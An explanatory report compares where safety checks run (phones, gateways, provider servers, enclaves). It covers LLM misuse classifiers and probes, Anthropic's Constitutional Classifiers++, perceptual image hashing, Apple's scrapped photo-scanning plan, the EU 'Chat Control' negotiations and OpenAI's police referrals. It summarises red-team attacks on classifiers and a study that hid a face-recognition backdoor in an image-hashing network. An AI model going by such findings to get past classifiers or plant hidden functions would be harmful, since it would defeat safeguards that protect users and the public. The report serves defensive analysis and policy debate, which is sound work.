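Training can matter more than a model's size. Before Zhang and colleagues trained it, their phone model interrupted 76% of the harmless tasks. On 3,095 deliberately difficult examples, the three-billion-parameter classifier in *RealGuard* (2026) had an F1 score of 94, compared with 88 for a rival with eight billion parameters.

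The choice of harmless examples also changes the results. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports on four public classifiers, each adjusted to a 1% false-alarm rate. Google's ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of harmful prompts when the harmless ones were ordinary requests, but only 15% to 31% when the harmless ones looked dangerous. WildGuard stayed above 97% throughout. A hospital's messages about overdoses, poisons and suicide can look dangerous even when they are harmless, so a hospital should test a gateway classifier on its own messages before using it. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested six such classifiers as supplied and found them unreliable when the task changed.

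The probe has only about 350,000 parameters, so a phone could easily run it if given Beam's activations. When Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that the security company Gray Swan had made on Beam, the probe cut the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. An attack counted as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the reply, when a user might already have read some of it. The labels for what was harmful also came from language models. Even so, the result suggests the server's main advantage is access to the model's internals, more than room for a bigger classifier.

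### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on invented examples based on written rules about what to allow. The main published tests cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

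In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the system in stages and paid people to attack each version. They counted a weakness as serious if a single attack method got usefully detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Version | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Share of ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
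|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, which judges prompt and reply separately | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| A cheap classifier first, then a better one for suspicious cases | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| A probe first, then a probe and a classifier together | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Cunningham and colleagues ran the last version on a month of real traffic, recording what it would have refused without blocking anything. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, a more expensive classifier. If the 2025 design adds about 24% to the cost of running a model, the new one adds less than 1%.

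The reduction in computing is well supported, but the gain in security is less certain. Attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final version, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the 2025 design. If the final version were as weak as the 2025 design, attackers would still find one or none in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time. Little of the apparent drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% is due to the redesign, because the 2025 design refused only 0.073% of requests when Cunningham and colleagues reran it.

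Reading the reply together with the prompt made the check stronger and less likely to refuse needlessly. A check on the user's device could do this too, but only after the reply had arrived, whereas the server can stop a reply halfway.

### Matching pictures on a phone

Matching images is simpler than judging text. A program reduces each picture to a short fingerprint that changes little when someone resizes the picture, then compares it with the fingerprints of known illegal images. NeuralHash produces a 96-bit fingerprint.

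How often image matching makes mistakes depends on how close a match has to be. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) used deliberately loose settings, at which NeuralHash and PDQ, a similar program from Facebook, each wrongly matched 1% of harmless pictures. That would mean about 50 false matches on a phone with 5,000 photos. An actual scanning system would use a much stricter setting, but stricter settings miss more altered copies. *Bugs in our Pockets* cites a study in which barely visible changes stopped the match for 99.9% of images. Settings loose enough to catch those copies would have flagged too many pictures for people to check.

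Unrelated pictures also sometimes match by accident. More worryingly, within 48 hours of NeuralHash's code being published, people had deliberately made harmless pictures that matched. If phones reported matches automatically, someone could get an innocent person reported by sending them such a picture. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) concluded that NeuralHash wasn't robust and that companies shouldn't install it or similar scanners on people's devices.

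*Bugs in our Pockets* notes that altered pictures can defeat matching on a server as well as on a device, though an attacker has less to study when the matching runs on a server. Anthropic makes most of its child-safety reports from matches on its servers, but its published counts don't show how many of those reports were mistaken.

### A billion messages a day

Suppose a service handles a billion messages a day and one in a million is harmful, which makes 1,000 harmful messages. A check that detects 90% of them, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless messages, flags 900 harmful messages and misses 100. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,999,000, which is about a million harmless messages. The share of flagged messages that are harmful is:

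900 / (900 + 999,999) ≈ 0.09%

About one flag in 1,100 is right, even though the check sounds accurate. Reviewing each flag for one minute would take about 2,100 people working eight hours a day. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a thousandfold, to about one in a million. At a false-alarm rate of 3.8%, the best in the test of single prompts, the check would flag 38 million harmless messages a day.

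A check's reliability depends heavily on how rare the harm is. If one message in 1,000 were harmful, the same check would be right about nearly half of the messages it flagged. Automatic checks work better for spam than for weapons partly because spam is more common.

A second classifier can reduce the number of false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 1,000 false alarms and 810 harmful messages would remain flagged. In practice the mistakes overlap, because both classifiers may flag a nurse's question about a poison. Cunningham and colleagues found that the judgements of a probe and a separate classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, which helps explain why combining a probe with a classifier worked well.

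The number of innocent people whose messages are read depends on where the check runs and what it does after flagging a message. For the gateway, the table divides the same billion messages among 20,000 organisations.

| Where the check runs | What happens to the million false alarms | Innocent messages read by a person each day |
|---|---|---|
| Device that only warns | The user sees an unnecessary warning | None |
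| Device that reports to an authority | The device sends them to reviewers | Up to a million |
| Gateways | Each security team gets 50 | Up to a million |
| Provider that blocks automatically | The user gets a refusal or a weaker model | None |
| Provider with 21 reviewers | The reviewers read a sample | About 10,000 |
| Enclave that stores nothing | The user gets a refusal | None, unless the user reports the chat |
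| Records held by the customer | The customer's security team gets them | Up to a million |

No company can read a million flags a day, but a hospital's security officer can read 50 in under an hour, and may know the people who wrote them. The gateway may therefore expose more innocent messages to a human reader than the provider does. At these rates the officer would find a harmful message about once every three weeks, and may stop paying attention after reading a thousand harmless ones in between.

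Reviewers at the provider would find about nine harmful messages among the 10,000 if they picked at random. They would find more by starting with the messages the classifier scored highest, but mostly the obvious cases. A false alarm does more damage when a device reports on encrypted messages, because no outsider could otherwise have read the message.

### Failing open and failing closed

A check can also stop running. Engineers say it fails open if messages then go through unchecked, and fails closed if the system blocks them.

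Anthropic's biology classifiers were off for its contractors' traffic for eleven months. They had failed open, meaning messages still went through, and nobody noticed. The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, according to Constantin's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic conceded that many of the outside firms that vetted the contractors couldn't have screened out a would-be weapon maker. Sending a forbidden test message through every route each day would probably have exposed the fault on the first day.

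Failing closed can shut out permitted users, as it did after the June export controls barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality during a conversation, so it suspended both models for everyone. A set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, almost three weeks after the suspension.

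If a classifier breaks, a provider with several models could send all traffic to a weaker one until engineers fix it. People would still get answers, but not from the model that could do the most harm. Anthropic does something similar with messages that Fable 5's classifiers flag, which a weaker model answers. According to Anthropic, if users turn this switching off, the conversation pauses instead, and they can reword the message or send it to a weaker model themselves.

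*Bugs in our Pockets* recommends that a scanner fail in a way that is safe for the user. If it failed, a redactor on the clerk's laptop would hold back the letter, and a scanner that reports people would report nothing. An enclave already protects the user in this way when verification fails. But if a classifier inside it failed, the provider would have no transcripts to check afterwards.

### The best place for each task

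Redaction belongs on the device or at the gateway, since users have little reason to attack it and a failure that blocks a message delays them by only a few minutes. Names are also common enough that false alarms don't outnumber correct detections. If one in ten of a billion messages contains a name, a check with the same 90% detection rate and 0.1% false-alarm rate would correctly flag 90 million messages and wrongly flag 900,000. Current detectors do worse than that on unfamiliar text, but a bigger detector on the provider's servers would run only after the provider had received the names.

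A check on the provider's servers is clearly more reliable against someone seeking help with a weapon or a cyberattack. The attacker can't remove it, the classifier can use the model's activations, and the provider can replace the classifier within weeks when someone finds a way past it. The strongest results come from checks that block automatically, without needing a person to read the message. An enclave could run the same checks, though its operator would take longer to find out when they failed. Detecting attacks spread over many conversations still requires some record of those conversations.

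Checking an AI agent's actions is more like redaction than misuse detection, because the user wants the check to work. A phone can run the check privately, but even the best phone model in Zhang and colleagues' test let nearly a fifth of the harmful actions go ahead. For a large payment, asking the user to confirm would be safer than relying on the phone's model alone.

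## Whether a check leads to wider surveillance

A check that finds one kind of content can usually find another if someone changes its list, model or instructions. *Function creep* is the use of a check, or the data it gathers, for purposes beyond the original one. The most heated debate about function creep concerns client-side scanning, and it intensified in August 2021, when Apple announced a plan to scan photos on iPhones.

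### Apple's plan

Apple wanted to find known child abuse images among the photos customers kept in iCloud, its online storage. At the time it could have matched those photos on its own servers, as other companies did, but its design moved part of the matching to the phone so that Apple would learn nothing about most customers' pictures.

Child protection groups such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) supplied the list of forbidden images as fingerprints. Apple said it would use only fingerprints supplied by at least two groups working under different governments. It then scrambled, or "blinded", the list with a secret key and built the result into the phone's operating system. Someone who took the phone apart would find the list but couldn't recover the fingerprints.

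Before uploading a photo, the phone would compute the photo's fingerprint with NeuralHash and use it to look up one scrambled entry in the list. The phone would make a key from that entry and use it to encrypt a small file that Apple called a safety voucher, which held the fingerprint and a low-resolution copy of the photo. Apple's servers could remove this encryption only if the photo's fingerprint matched the one behind the entry. The phone couldn't determine whether there was a match.

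A match still wouldn't show Apple the picture, because the copy inside the voucher had a second lock, and each matching voucher supplied only one piece of that key. The method, called threshold secret sharing, relies on the number of points needed to determine a curve. A straight line takes two, because infinitely many lines pass through any one point. Apple hid the key in a curve that takes 30 points to determine, and each match supplied one point, so the servers couldn't open any of the copies until an account had 30 matches. A reviewer at Apple would then look at the low-resolution copies, and if they showed abuse, Apple would disable the account and report it to NCMEC.

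Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. That is plausible for accidental matches. If the program wrongly matched one photo in a million, someone with 100,000 photos would probably have no false matches, let alone the 30 needed to flag the account. The estimate doesn't cover harmless pictures that someone has deliberately altered to match. Apple proposed to catch those with a second matching program on its servers and the human reviewer.

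### The withdrawal

More than 90 civil society organisations asked Apple that August to drop the plan, and much of their concern was that governments would order the company to add other pictures to the list. Few critics were worried mainly about accuracy. Apple replied that it would refuse such orders, but the system couldn't enforce that promise, and Apple has to obey the law in every country where it sells phones.

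Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and cancelled it in December 2022. The same day it cancelled the plan, it announced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud photos, which prevents it from matching pictures on its servers for customers who turn it on. It kept the feature that warns children about nude photos and reports to nobody. When a child safety group pressed it again in 2023, Apple answered that scanning for one type of content would open the door to bulk surveillance. Apple had commercial reasons to end the dispute, but it had also designed the most careful published version of the idea before coming to agree with its critics.

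### What a scanner on the phone adds

In *Bugs in our Pockets*, published two months after Apple's announcement, fourteen security researchers argue against scanning on the device. A scanner on a server can examine only what people send there, they argue, while a scanner on a phone can also examine a diary entry that its owner never meant to send. Apple's program would have scanned only photos bound for iCloud, but that limit was a choice in the software. The researchers think a minimal change would make such a scanner report anything stored on the device. Police could then search everyone's phone without a warrant or any suspicion.

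What a scanner could access on a phone depends on where it runs. A scanner in a messaging app can access only that app, and people who want to avoid it can switch to another. A scanner in the operating system would have the same powers as the spyware that police install on a suspect's phone with a warrant. It could copy files, record passwords and switch on the microphone.

The researchers also worry that nobody outside can check the list. Possessing the images is a crime, so the groups that keep the list can't publish what is on it. A government could order a company to add something else, and a criminal could bribe or hack the people who maintain it. An attacker could even fool honest staff by altering an illegal image until its fingerprint matched that of, say, a photo of the Tiananmen protests. The staff would see an illegal image and add it to the list, and every phone holding the protest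 photo would then report a match.

The scanner would also give attackers a new way in, because it needs regular updates and has permission to report on the owner. French and Dutch police took over the update server of EncroChat, a messaging app popular with drug dealers, and sent users a doctored version that made their messages easy to intercept. Criminals or a foreign state could try the same with a scanner on everyone's phone.

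The clearest real case is Green Dam, a program that the Chinese government ordered in 2009 for all PCs sold in China. The government advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also looked for phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement, and reported them to the authorities. Its bugs let any website that a user visited take control of the computer. Green Dam shows that a check can lead to wider surveillance, though the actions of a state that censors openly are weak evidence of what a democracy would do.

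### The case for scanning

In July 2022, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, who were technical directors at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and its cyber security arm, published the best-known reply, *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*. They thought the debate had wrongly treated online child abuse as one problem, and they described seven kinds of harm, from teenagers sharing pictures of each other to live-streamed abuse, each of which would need its own tool.

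To find known child abuse images, Levy and Robinson favoured matching on the device against a list that child protection groups in several countries agree on, so that no single government could add a picture. To stop grooming, in which an adult befriends a child online to abuse them, they suggested a language model on the child's phone that would warn the child and encourage them to report the conversation. No report would go out unless the child sent one. They found no reason why client-side scanning couldn't work safely in many situations, although they said it needed more research.

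The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse images and keeps one of the main lists of them, argues that matching is already widely used and protects privacy because nobody reads a message that doesn't match. Its strongest point is that the children in the pictures have a privacy interest of their own. Images of their abuse can circulate for decades, and a company that adopts end-to-end encryption can no longer find the copies on its servers.

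An international list protects well against open pressure from one government, but less well against mistakes. According to Lawfare's *The Law and Policy of Client-Side Scanning*, family photos of a young child in the bath have ended up in such databases, and it isn't clear how quickly the operators remove them. Somebody could also change other parts of the system besides the list.

### A face search hidden in an image matcher

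A matching program like NeuralHash is a neural network that its maker trains to produce fingerprints. In *Deep Perceptual Hashing Algorithms with Hidden Dual Purpose* (2023), Jain, Crețu and colleagues trained one network both to produce fingerprints and to recognise the face of one chosen person.

The network identified the target 67% of the time and matched copied images as well as an ordinary network did. It wasn't a general face recogniser, so tests on other people's faces would have shown nothing odd. An attacker could turn on the hidden function by adding one image to the list, and that image could look like illegal material. A child protection group that inspected every item on the list would therefore have approved it.

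A search that misses a third of photos is still useful for finding someone. If the misses were independent, a phone with five photos of the target would report at least one 99.6% of the time (1 − 0.33^5). Apple's threshold would have weakened the attack, since a phone would need about 45 photos of the person to produce 30 matches. An honest reviewer would then have seen 30 harmless pictures of the same face. The attacker also has to supply the network and choose the target before training it. So the experiment is most worrying for a system in which a government provides the software and receives the matches directly. It undermines the assurance that a scanner can only detect what is on its list.

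### The EU's long negotiation

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation that critics call "Chat Control". It would have let authorities order services to scan for child abuse material, including in encrypted messages. For end-to-end encrypted messages, that would have meant scanning on people's phones.

The European Parliament responded in 2023 that such orders should require judicial approval, a time limit and proof that nothing milder would work. The member states did not agree on a joint position until November 2025, when they dropped compulsory scanning in favour of letting companies scan voluntarily. TechRadar's *A disaster waiting to happen* lists Italy, the Czech Republic, Poland and the Netherlands as still opposed. Heise online's *Cybersecurity Experts* reports that scientists who had fought the proposal welcomed the end of compulsory scanning on devices but also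 objected to voluntary scanning.

EU rules on confidential communications prevent messaging services from searching their users' messages, but in 2021 the EU passed a three-year exception, later extended, that let companies scan unencrypted messages for child abuse material. In March 2026 the Parliament voted by a majority of one against letting software assess unknown material, according to the campaigner and former member Patrick Breyer, quoted in Tsai's *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (2025). The exception expired on 3 April. More than 245 organisations condemned the lapse in Child Helpline International's *Joint Statement on the End of EU Legal Basis to Detect CSA*, and the signatories of IWF's *Joint Statement Calling for a Durable Legal Framework to Protect Children* (2026) warned that companies would lose the legal clarity they needed to find and remove abuse images.

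The member states brought the exception back in July, and it now runs until 3 April 2028. The law was meant to last three years but will by then have applied for most of seven. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) notes that encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal remain exempt. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo scan under the exception.

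The negotiators still disagree about what should replace it. According to Meister (2026) in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, the governments want to let services scan everybody, while the Parliament wants to require them to scan suspects. In November at least nine countries supported voluntary searches for known images, new images and grooming, according to a German diplomatic cable summarised in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Others would allow searches only for known images. Talks on 29 September ended without a deal.

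By June the three institutions had provisionally agreed to leave end-to-end encrypted content out of the regulation, a condition the Parliament had set for discussing detection at all. That agreement now looks less secure. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) describes a leaked proposal from Ireland, which chairs the member states' meetings, to remove the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could permit client-side scanning. Each company would then decide for itself whether to scan phones, as Apple did.

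By 1 December, 594 researchers had signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. According to the Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026), their main argument is that software can't reliably detect abuse material or grooming and that its false alarms would expose millions of people's private information. The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss their position. The next negotiation is due on 8 December, but Reuter thought a deal then was far from certain.

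Both sides of the argument about function creep can use this history. Over four years the proposal shrank from compulsory scanning that included encrypted messages to voluntary scanning that, for now, excludes them, so a democracy can evidently stop such a plan from growing. But the temporary exception keeps coming back, and the protection for encryption is at risk again six months after the negotiators agreed on it.

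### Scanning only suspects, with a judge's approval

The German Bar Association's position is close to the Parliament's. Its president, Stefan von Raumer, says that any search of private messages should rest on a concrete suspicion, require a judge's order, and be limited to named suspects and known abuse material. He also says lawyers' messages to their clients should stay confidential. He thinks making scanning voluntary for companies doesn't solve the problem, because they would still be searching the messages of people who aren't suspected of anything.

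Most democracies apply this rule to tapping phones and searching houses. A judge can refuse a request, and an order against one person doesn't become an order against everyone when the government changes. Searching only suspects also makes the alarms more reliable. In the previous section's example, one message in a million was harmful and one flag in 1,100 was correct. If one message in 100 from suspects were illegal, nine in ten of the same check's flags would be correct.

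The drawback of the rule is that scanning is often how the police find a suspect in the first place. According to Lawfare, abuse images are so widely distributed that watching chosen recipients is ineffectual, if not impossible. A child who is being groomed may be the only person who knows about it, and may not see it as abuse. Several governments also worry about delay. *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026) reports that the Irish presidency, in a note on the September talks, insisted that new rules mustn't hinder or slow down voluntary scanning. The presidency also said it had no mandate to accept the Parliament's targeted orders for private messages. Some member states opposed orders against particular users, while others opposed orders that would lead to indiscriminate scanning.

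Adopting the judge's rule means accepting that some abuse will go undiscovered, as societies already do when they forbid the police to search every home. Opponents of the rule have to explain why messages deserve less protection than homes. They usually say that a program looking for known images reveals nothing about anybody else. The strength of that argument depends on whether the program can be kept to that task.

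A judge's order against one person can also affect a service's other users. *Podchasov v Russia*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in February 2024, began when Russia's security service ordered the messaging app Telegram to help decrypt the messages of six terrorism suspects. Telegram refused, saying it couldn't do so without weakening encryption for all its users. The Court agreed that a duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages risked this, and found the duty disproportionate. It also objected to a Russian rule requiring services to store everyone's messages for six months, and to a system that gave the security service access without requiring it to show the company a judge's authorisation.

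The judgment concerned decryption, not scanning, so it doesn't settle the EU dispute. It does suggest that having named suspects isn't enough to justify a tool that exposes everyone else. *Bugs in our Pockets* similarly argues that installing a scanner on one suspect's phone after a court order could be acceptable, but that a scanner on every phone would put all the owners at risk from attackers, even if it stayed dormant until a judge activated it.

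### When the provider already has the text

A provider can widen a check on its own servers without installing anything on users' phones. Large companies first used image matching on their servers to find child abuse images, and in 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to share fingerprints of terrorist propaganda. That extension took only an agreement among four companies, though many people would call it sensible. Similarly, an order in a copyright case turned chats that OpenAI had kept for its own reasons into evidence.

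OpenAI built its misuse checks to enforce its own rules. In August 2025 it said that when the checks detect a user planning to hurt other people, a small team reads the conversation and can close the account. If the reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company may tell the police. At that time it wasn't reporting users to the police for talking about harming themselves, out of respect for their privacy.

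On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, most of them at a secondary school, in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had closed the killer's account the previous June, after its systems flagged conversations involving gun violence. Staff discussed telling the police but decided that the chats didn't show credible or imminent planning. The company contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the attack.

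Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI, and the justice minister warned that the government would impose changes if the company didn't make them quickly. OpenAI loosened its criteria for referrals, set up a direct contact with the police, and said that under the new rules it would have reported the account. The lawsuits over the deaths followed in April.

The case is a strong argument for server-side checks, because the classifier flagged the user eight months before the attack. It is a weaker argument for reporting more people, because it is uncertain what a report would have achieved. The police had already been to the home several times over mental health concerns and had once taken away guns that they later returned. But a report that someone from that household was describing gun violence to a chatbot might have made them look again.

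Lower thresholds also catch more people who mean no harm, such as novelists and teenagers who are angry for an evening. A mistaken referral gives the police a private conversation and may send armed officers to someone's door. No judge reviews the referral first, as one would under the Parliament's proposal for messages. If OpenAI fails to report someone who goes on to kill, it faces headlines and lawsuits, while a harmless person it does report may never learn why the police came, so a company that wants to protect itself will tend to report more.

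Few laws specify where providers should set the threshold for reporting a user. The US duty to report child abuse material doesn't cover threats of violence. California's new rules on safety incidents and companion chatbots don't require companies to report a user's threats to the police. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities when they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, but a chatbot is less clearly a hosting service than a social network is.

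A law on referrals could reduce function creep or increase it. A company can now change its criteria for referral whenever it likes. A statute could define the danger that justifies a report, and require the company to count its referrals and to tell users about them afterwards. A vague duty to report anything worrying, backed by fines, would increase function creep.

### Who could change the check, and who would notice

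Three questions in Lawfare's article apply to AI prompts as well as photos: who controls the list, who learns of a match and who can audit the system.

| Where the check runs | Who can change what it looks for | Who learns of a match | Could outsiders notice a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device that only warns | The software's maker | The user | Often, by examining the software |
| Device that reports | The maker, the keepers of the list, and a government that can compel either | The maker, and perhaps the police | They could see that the list had changed, but not what had been added |
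| Organisation's gateway | The employer and its supplier | The employer's security team | Only if the employer tells staff or an insider speaks up |
| Provider's servers | The provider, or a government that can compel it | The provider's reviewers and anyone they inform | Hardly, unless the provider or a court reveals it |
| Enclave with a public log | The provider, by releasing a new version | The user, if the enclave sends no reports | They could see that the software had changed, and some could inspect it |

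Changes to a check are easiest to detect when it runs on a phone, but they could also reach furthest there. Apple planned to publish a single fingerprint of its whole list so that people could confirm that every phone had the same list. This would have exposed a special list on one dissident's phone, but not a bad entry in the list on every phone.

An employer running the check at a gateway could add a journalist's name to a rule that looks for patients' record numbers, and then see which employees had mentioned her to a chatbot. Employees couldn't discover this from their own computers. The harm would be limited to work traffic, since the employer can't read what they type at home on their own phones.

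When a check runs on the provider's servers, users see only its refusals. They can compare what was refused, and researchers can send test messages to map what a classifier blocks, but neither method reveals a classifier that lets a message through and secretly sends a copy to someone. Published statistics would help a little. From 1 February 2027, companies that use the EU's scanning exception must publish statistics on their matches, error rates and false positives, according to Alexandersson. The rule covers messaging services, not chatbots. A sudden jump in matches would prompt questions, although it wouldn't show what the software had started looking for.

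An enclave's public log would at least show that a classifier had changed, though outsiders couldn't see what Meta's private classifiers now refuse.

Some systems are designed in ways that make them hard to expand. *Bugs in our Pockets* gives the example of phone-tapping systems that can handle only a limited number of taps at once, so they can't be used to listen to everyone, even if the law allowed it. The check that stops photocopiers from copying banknotes does nothing else. A redactor on a hospital clerk's laptop has some of this protection, because making it report her would require new code that sends reports, and anyone monitoring the laptop's traffic might notice them. A provider that already holds the clerk's prompts can start reporting her by giving its reviewers a new instruction.
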